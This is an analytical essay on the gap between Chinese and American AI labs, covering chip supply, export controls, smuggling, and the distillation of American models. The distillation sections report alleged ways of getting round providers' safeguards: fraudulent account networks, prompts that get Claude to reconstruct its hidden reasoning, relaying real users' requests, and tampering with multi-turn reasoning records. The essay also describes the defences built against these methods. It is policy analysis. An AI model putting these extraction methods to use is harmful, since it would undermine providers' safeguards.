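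A chip shortage tends to delay large new models first, because smaller updates can reuse an existing model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects limits on rented compute to have a major effect on the big pre-training runs behind flagship models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, in November 2026, while its planned flagship GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion, was behind schedule.

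Compute shortages also limit experiments early on, but outsiders can't see this because labs don't report the ideas they never tried. Qian writes that these shortages leave researchers in China less free to test new ideas, which makes it harder for Chinese labs to attract people from American ones.

Serving models to users is the easiest work to move to weaker chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to train them. Labs that release their models' weights also have less of this work to do, because others can run the models.

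### Who has the compute?

The seven-to-one ratio comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and data on China's own production to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. In Epoch's other counts, China has between 5% and 15% of the world's AI compute.

| What Epoch AI counted | Date | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by country of destination, since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips |
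| Chips by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Performance of known chip clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All the Chinese figures are uncertain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

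These shares don't count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud providers don't publish the amount, and apparently don't report it to the US government either. So China's true share could be noticeably higher than 10%.

One American lab, OpenAI, has nearly as much compute as all of China. Epoch's median estimates imply that the chips in China, including smuggled ones, totaled about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, up from 386,000 in 2024 and 103,000 in 2023.

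The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the American stock has grown at that rate, it was the size of China's current stock about 22 months ago. The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller, about six months.

This comparison is crude because it uses national totals. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers (about half, in OpenAI's case in 2025), and a lab needs only part of a country's chips to train one model. But the difference is large enough to suggest that Chinese labs get more capability from each chip, by using it more efficiently, learning from the leaders, or both.

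### Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and Epoch AI has compared them with Nvidia's. The strongest, the Ascend 950DT, was due in the last quarter of 2026. In 8-bit arithmetic it is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* lists Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second in dense workloads, 17.5 times the Ascend's 2 quadrillion.

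Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, that is 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using the high end of Epoch's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Huawei designed one version of the 950 around slower memory and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch estimates that about a third of the 1.5 million chips will use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of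 Nvidia's through 2028.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic about production of the processors themselves. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processor dies a month, and conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The two analyses are compatible because a factory can make millions of processors and still lack the memory they need.

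Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. The software is harder to fix. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training with Western chips whenever they can get them.

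DeepSeek ran into these limits in 2025. After officials encouraged it to use Huawei's technology, it tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and had to delay the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

Meituan may have done better since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the company's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already handle a large training run. But Meituan's recent models have no score in Epoch's September data, so it is unclear how close to the frontier a model trained this way can get.

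### Electricity and money

China's abundant electricity helps it use inefficient chips. The Horinger data center, which uses Huawei's older Ascend chips, needs 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. So the Ascend chips use roughly twice as much power for the same peak speed.

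China has so much electricity that the power Huawei's chips need is a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle. Huawei chips equivalent to a million H100s would need about 2 gigawatts, roughly what OpenAI already uses. But however cheap the power is, the new Huawei chips available this year are equivalent to only 880,000 H100s. Qian adds that industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's electricity, so the national total is a poor guide to how much is available for AI.

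Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia, though the two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A determined government could pay the difference, but it can't buy chips that Huawei lacks the memory to build. In June 2026, TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* found that the gap between demand for compute and supply in China was widening.

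Chinese companies spend heavily on chips when they are allowed to. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7% of its total, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Culper Research links more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year to Chinese demand. Culper is a short seller that had warned about Nvidia's dependence on China, so its figure should be treated with caution. But Nvidia's reported figure understates Chinese demand because some sales go through other countries.

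### Four years of export controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, items for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. About a month later, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, chips for Chinese customers that stayed within the new limits. According to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia to delay launch of AI chip in China, say sources* (2023), a tighter rule in October 2023 barred both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had most of the company's newest AI features but less computing power.

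In December 2024, BIS issued a new rule covering high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The shortage of HBM now limits Huawei more than anything else.

New controls followed in April 2025. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) expected them to cut imported chips' share of China's AI server market from 63% in 2024 to about 42%, with Chinese chips rising to 40%. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter it reported that August. By then Beijing was also warning companies not to buy the chip, citing security and quality.

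The US then eased its export controls in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse certain chip exports to China with a case-by-case review. This opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the US.

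Janet Egan, who co-wrote a report on the H200 policy for the Center for a New American Security, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That is plausible, since an H200 has about the arithmetic speed of an H100, and three million of them would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Washington permitted the exports, but Chinese customs officials blocked the first imports, so the chips did not immediately reach Chinese data centers.

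The newest rule, on rented chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 newer Nvidia chips by the count in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That is less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger, so any serious training run would exceed it. Linked data centers count together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a job among several small sites.

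The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will consider each case separately. The rule's effect could therefore range from a near-total ban to extra paperwork, depending on how many licenses BIS grants.

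### Smuggling and foreign data centers

Chinese companies have had two ways around these controls: they could smuggle chips into China or use chips that stayed abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. Epoch reached this range using two methods. One starts from reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and corrects for false reports and undetected cases. The other uses evidence about sellers and volumes on the Chinese black market. The two results should roughly agree, since smugglers have to divert each chip before anyone can resell it, and they overlap substantially.

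Trade records offer some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

Renting was simpler and, until recently, seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the loophole to the October 2023 rule, which banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether this covered a data center in Malaysia that keeps the chips and sells computing time on them to a Chinese company. BIS now says the rule has prohibited such rentals since 2023. This will surprise many of the companies involved, because BIS declined to enforce related restrictions in 2025.

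Southeast Asia's data centers grew partly by serving Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Ko reports in *Jensen Huang scandal shakes Southeast Asia's data centers* that ByteDance accounts for 70% of business at DayOne, a Singaporean operator that earns most of its revenue in Malaysia.

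Ko also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Alibaba through Malaysian data centers and has related contracts worth at least $13.3 billion. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export restriction list on 23 November 2026. The company denies any illegal transfers and, according to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*, says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found none.

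### Have the controls changed the lag?

Chinese developers' own accounts suggest that a lack of chips slows them down. DeepSeek's chief executive could get less than a tenth of the Huawei chips he wanted for a frontier model. Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. The same person estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

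Moonshot's lag behind the frontier grows between releases of its Kimi flagships. If the interval between them doubled from six months to twelve, and each flagship were still as close to the frontier on its release day as before, Moonshot's longest lag would grow by six months and its average lag by three. China's lag would grow less if Moonshot released smaller updates in between or another Chinese company passed it.

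The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence about chips than Tom's Hardware suggests. Reuters reports that the model was already late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The new limits on rented compute could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The dates also fit Reuters' account better, because Z.ai had planned to release the model in November and the limits took effect only on November 19.

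The best evidence against a large effect is that, after several rounds of export controls, Chinese models' lag in July 2026 was if anything shorter than its average for 2023 to 2025. This happened even as Chinese companies' share of the world's AI chips fell, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Chinese labs may even have become more efficient because chips are scarce. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin says that the chip curbs forced them to be "more creative and efficient" and that they build comparable models for a tenth of the cost. Alibaba's Qwen3 lends this some support, since it nearly matched Grok 4 after a small training run. However, American labs can use efficient methods too, and they have far more chips to run them on.

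Kimi K3 is also a poor example of what a lab can do without American chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centers with advanced Nvidia chips. So K3's success is probably better evidence of the gap in the controls than of how well a lab could manage under complete ones.

The controls may also be slow to take effect. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China for about a year, and chips keep working for years after a ban. Huawei could draw on its stock of foreign memory through 2026, and rented chips were available until November. If these supplies run out at about the same time, the controls could start to have a strong effect in 2027, and a lag measured in July 2026 would be a poor measure of their full effect.

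Even a perfectly measured lag wouldn't show how much the export controls have mattered, because nobody knows how Chinese labs would have done without them. A steady lag of half a year could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they held Chinese labs back just enough to stop them from catching up. The controls may also have helped Huawei by giving it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, and this benefit to China could take longer to appear than the harm.

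The chip shortage has probably set Chinese labs back by some months, since compute is useful at every stage and the people who lack it say so. Nobody knows how many months. The November rule may allow a better estimate because it should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have been working with Huawei. But the crackdown on distillation in the same months will make the rule's effect harder to isolate.

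### What could end the advantage?

China would gain compute most quickly by getting more American chips, which could happen if the US licensed large exports of H200s or approved most of the applications from overseas data centers. Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe, although the new rule applies there too. Better enforcement would reduce China's compute. If Epoch's median estimate is right, stopping all smuggling would have left China with about a third less compute by the end of 2025.

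Domestic chips will take longer. Epoch's figures for 2026 contradict a Huawei executive's claim in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. In its September 2026 forecast, Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. China should produce much more HBM by then, and Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But chip speed then becomes the bigger problem, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China and Epoch doesn't expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

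Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking layers of circuits, a method called LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier and to make them with a more advanced process.

But Chinese labs don't need to match Nvidia's total output to train a frontier model. A few large clusters that run reliably for months might be enough, though the forecasts on this are less certain. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the switch to Chinese hardware could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

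Forecasts about compute have held up better than forecasts about models. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones that year, while the US would keep a large advantage in total compute. The US kept that advantage, but by December the best Chinese model was still more than seven months behind on Epoch's index.

Cheap power could matter much more after 2030 than it does now. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the US in both compute and frontier AI after that date. The commenter reasons that China might by then have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology for printing the smallest transistors, just as a shortage of electricity starts to hold back American data centers. Both conditions are speculative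 but plausible. If China could make enough good chips, its large electricity supply would become an advantage, and American export controls could do little about it.

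## How much do followers gain from the leader's work?

Chinese labs stay within about half a year of the American frontier with a fraction of the chips, partly by learning from the leaders. American companies and officials call much of this learning theft. There is strong evidence that Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. How much this helps them is much less clear, though the available estimates put the benefit at months rather than years.

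### Why it costs less to come second

A leader has to find out which ideas work, and most don't, so a follower gains by skipping many of the failures. When OpenAI's first reasoning model succeeded in late 2024, every other lab learned, before anyone had published the details, that the method was worth the computing power it used. scaling01 lists this advantage first among the possible reasons for China's rapid progress.

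The details also tend to spread. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) points out that a secret about training may be a single sentence long, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. Toner leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Some secrets are stolen. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips.

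Followers can also buy what the leaders use. *GLM-5.3*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese labs and may be selling them the same training environments that American labs use. An environment is a practice task with an automatic way of checking the result, and designing good ones takes a lot of work.

Papers and open weights are free to everyone. At present they probably help American labs more than Chinese labs, because most of the best open models are Chinese. A Chinese lab that wants to learn from a closed model like Claude has to collect its answers.

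### What distillation can and can't copy

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the original version, from 2015, the student learned to reproduce all the probabilities the teacher assigned, such as a 70% chance of one word coming next and a 20% chance of another. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for this, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Rivals therefore write many prompts in the area they want to improve, send them to the teacher, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the text of the rest.

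The most valuable text to train on is the teacher model's reasoning, which labs usually hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a lab can use such grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning.

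Learning from the leader's model can save a follower a lot of work. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, the leader has to generate about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. A follower that can query the leader's improved model needs only one answer. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. These were ideal conditions, since DeepSeek owned both models and could see everything the more powerful one produced.

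Distillation can't copy a whole model. Toner describes it as a way to speed up or skip some phases of training, and the student still needs a capable base model and hardware to train it on. Interconnects says that reinforcement learning works on the student's own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and they can't come from another model. Answers from a strong teacher sometimes make the student worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case.

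A student model also can't learn from answers the teacher model refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at programming, since Anthropic's safeguards block the most dangerous requests. That explanation fits K3 well, but it fits poorly with GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that became the strongest open-weight model at hacking. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from American models. Either the safeguards let some dangerous requests through, or Z.ai developed much of the skill itself.

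### What the Americans allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. The labs went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign while it was running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

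Anthropic's later figures are much larger. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives the spring count for Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give the summer counts from Anthropic's September threat report.

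| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

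The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so nobody should add those figures together.

How much such numbers matter depends on how much training text they represent. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in February. That is much more than the roughly 20 billion tokens that Olmo 3, an American open model Lambert worked on, used at the comparable stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. On the same assumption, the Alibaba total for May to July would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

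The summer campaigns also used a new method. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests on to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. These requests are harder to spot than bulk queries because real people wrote them.

OpenAI has made similar claims with fewer details. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract hidden reasoning that involved more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group of those users to people linked to Moonshot.

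On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the most comprehensive government statement on distillation, naming six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that DeepSeek has run organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

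On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models, used it on Anthropic's Fable, and obtained restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3, given the dates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and the US government took Fable offline for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine K3 at the end of training, but hardly to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, but most of the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed during the ten-day period went to Opus models. If Moonshot relied heavily on Claude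 to train K3, it probably used mainly Opus.

### What Washington has done about it

The US government has mostly responded with accusations and advice. In April, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten any Chinese lab, and Anthropic's summer figures suggest he was right.

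Officials have tried not to condemn distillation itself, since American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July the administration defended legitimate distillation and open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of covert copying. The Commerce Department was also investigating how Chinese firms got advanced American chips. Talks about adding Moonshot to the department's export restriction list were still preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

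The September advisory recommends that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil a rival's training data more effectively than a ban, because the rival wouldn't know which answers to throw away. But The Next Web objects that any customer a company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

### Denials and public proof

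Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and Tom's Hardware reports that several of China's leading labs reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. None of the six companies in the September advisory replied to a request for comment from The Next Web's source. Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the US of making "unfounded accusations" and pursuing a monopoly, according to The Korea Times.

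Outsiders can't check most of the American claims. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that would prove the latest claims. Chinese models resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but the internet is now full of text from those models, so a Chinese model could pick up such habits without its lab sending Claude a single request.

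The accusers have interests too. Anthropic favors tighter export controls, and it argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. Still, several competing companies and three government agencies describe the same methods, and Anthropic's February account is specific enough that inventing it would have been reckless. Toner, who warns against exaggerating the importance of distillation, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies practice it. The evidence that the data they collected closed the gap is weaker.

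### What Chinese labs can do on their own

Some widely used AI methods come from China. DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which has the model answer the same problem several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average. This saves memory and computing time because there is no need to train a second model to estimate how well the first should do. Labs in many countries have adopted GRPO or built on it.

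More than half of the world's top AI researchers also did their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work there. Many of the others work for American labs, so both countries benefit from this training. Z.ai began at Tsinghua University, which Interconnects describes as home to many of China's best computer scientists. Researchers at Tsinghua released the first GLM model in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

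Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the most interesting test case. Z.ai says it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training, with "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". In about two months, the model, which has roughly 750 billion parameters, overtook the much larger Kimi K3 on many benchmarks. Interconnects argues that distillation doesn't explain this, because nobody can distill environments, the systems that run them or the algorithms that combine them.

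The argument is good but incomplete. An unchanged base model doesn't show that Z.ai worked alone, because a lab would use distilled data in post-training. A teacher model can also help make training environments. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says that some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and that Z.ai tried to distill Claude for GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond.

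Judging by the alleged quantities, Z.ai seems to have done much of the work itself. Billions of tokens are useful, but they are a small amount next to what Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took, unless the agencies meant many tens of billions. The tokens also don't replace the computing time Z.ai needed to run its own model through its practice tasks.

### How many months is distillation worth?

The only direct estimate is one expert's judgment. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times' source that China's gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the gap at three to six months, so it could grow by up to another three to six. Lambert doesn't think distillation is a crucial factor and doubts that anyone can express its effect as a time gap. Toner thinks it probably isn't even the main reason Chinese labs follow so closely.

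Differences between the Chinese companies support the skeptics. By Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax took almost 90 times as many exchanges from Claude as DeepSeek did, yet in September its best model scored 7.4 points below DeepSeek's on Epoch's index. Alibaba allegedly took over six times as many as Moonshot in the summer, yet scored slightly lower. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek may have drawn on other American models and the data taken in the summer may not have been used to train the models Epoch had scored. But if distillation were the main source of these companies' progress, its heaviest users would probably have scored higher.

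By contrast, if ByteDance's founder is right, refusing to distill sets a follower back, at least in the short run. Zhang Yiming told staff in July that the company would not use distillation, because it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leaders but make it difficult to surpass them. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. A lack of chips probably isn't the cause, since ByteDance rents more overseas computing power than most of its Chinese rivals.

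Zhang's view that a company can't take the lead by copying is popular but unproven. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, even though Anthropic had probably trained it partly on Opus's outputs. A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it if it also learns from something else. This is harder for a rival, though, because the leader keeps building new models and doesn't have to release them.

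### Old capabilities get cheaper anyway

A follower would benefit from waiting even if it copied nothing, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year. The study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predict text, so its figure leaves out most of the gains from post-training. A later paper by Ho and colleagues on combining benchmarks, which measures what models can do on tests, estimates that the fall was about sixfold a year.

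Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a capability level some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate is based on the smallest training run that has matched each level over time. The lower figure is the median across capability levels, and the higher one is a weighted average. Scher calls this a quick analysis that may contain serious mistakes.

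The catch-up figures are higher partly because they include only the compute used in a model's own training run. If a small model learned from a large one, the compute used to train the large one is left out. A rate of 60 therefore includes the effect of distillation, while a rate of 3 mostly doesn't.

For a follower, these rates translate into a delay. If the compute required falls by a factor r each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match today's frontier after

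t = ln 10 / ln r years

A tenth is a reasonable round number for China, between Epoch's seven-to-one ratio and 80,000 Hours' 16-to-one. The last column assumes that the follower's own compute also doubles every year.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Delay with constant compute | Delay if compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 15 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 11 months |
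| 16-fold | 10 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 6 months |

Only the highest rate gives a delay close to the actual lag of about half a year, and the rates that exclude distillation give a much longer one. But Chinese labs could stay this close without distillation if they put a larger share of their compute into their best model than American labs do. The table assumes equal shares, though American labs use a great deal of their compute to serve customers. If a Chinese lab can give its flagship a third as much compute as an American lab does, the sixfold rate alone brings the delay down to about seven months.

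The catch-up rate also isn't an independent explanation for the lag, because Chinese models that quickly match American ones using small training runs help raise the measured rate.

### Did the defenses of autumn 2026 slow anyone?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers harvest from Claude has fallen by around 90 to 99%. The company concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning. A classifier now blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, and wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic charges for blocked requests and often bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign.

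Anthropic also closed a loophole. When customers use Claude over several turns, they send back a record of its earlier reasoning, and distillers had learned to extract reasoning by changing the messages around that record. Anthropic says that new accounts can no longer do this on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models of that generation, and that no account can do it on Fable 5.2, which came out in November. So distillers with older accounts may still have been able to extract reasoning for a while.

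The Hindustan Times reports that these measures cost Anthropic perhaps 5–7% of its revenue, so the company evidently takes them seriously. In February, Lambert thought it almost impossible to restrict distillation fully. A 90% cut at one company is consistent with that, but it shows that a determined provider can do far more to restrict distillation than providers had been doing.

The size of the cut matters a lot. Alibaba's harvest peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the cut applies to exchanges, a 90% reduction from that peak would still leave about 300,000 a day, enough to equal MiniMax's February total in about six weeks. After a 99% reduction, reaching that total would take more than a year. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so part of the fall could be due to distillers getting better at hiding.

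Anthropic's defenses may have diverted distillation to another company's model more than they stopped it. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to query, and relied heavily on its answers for Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and neither the two labs nor OpenAI had confirmed it.

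Chinese models looked further behind in November than in September, and Reuters partly blamed better defenses for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But Artificial Analysis's new tests and November's American releases would have widened the gap in the rankings even if Chinese labs had lost no data.

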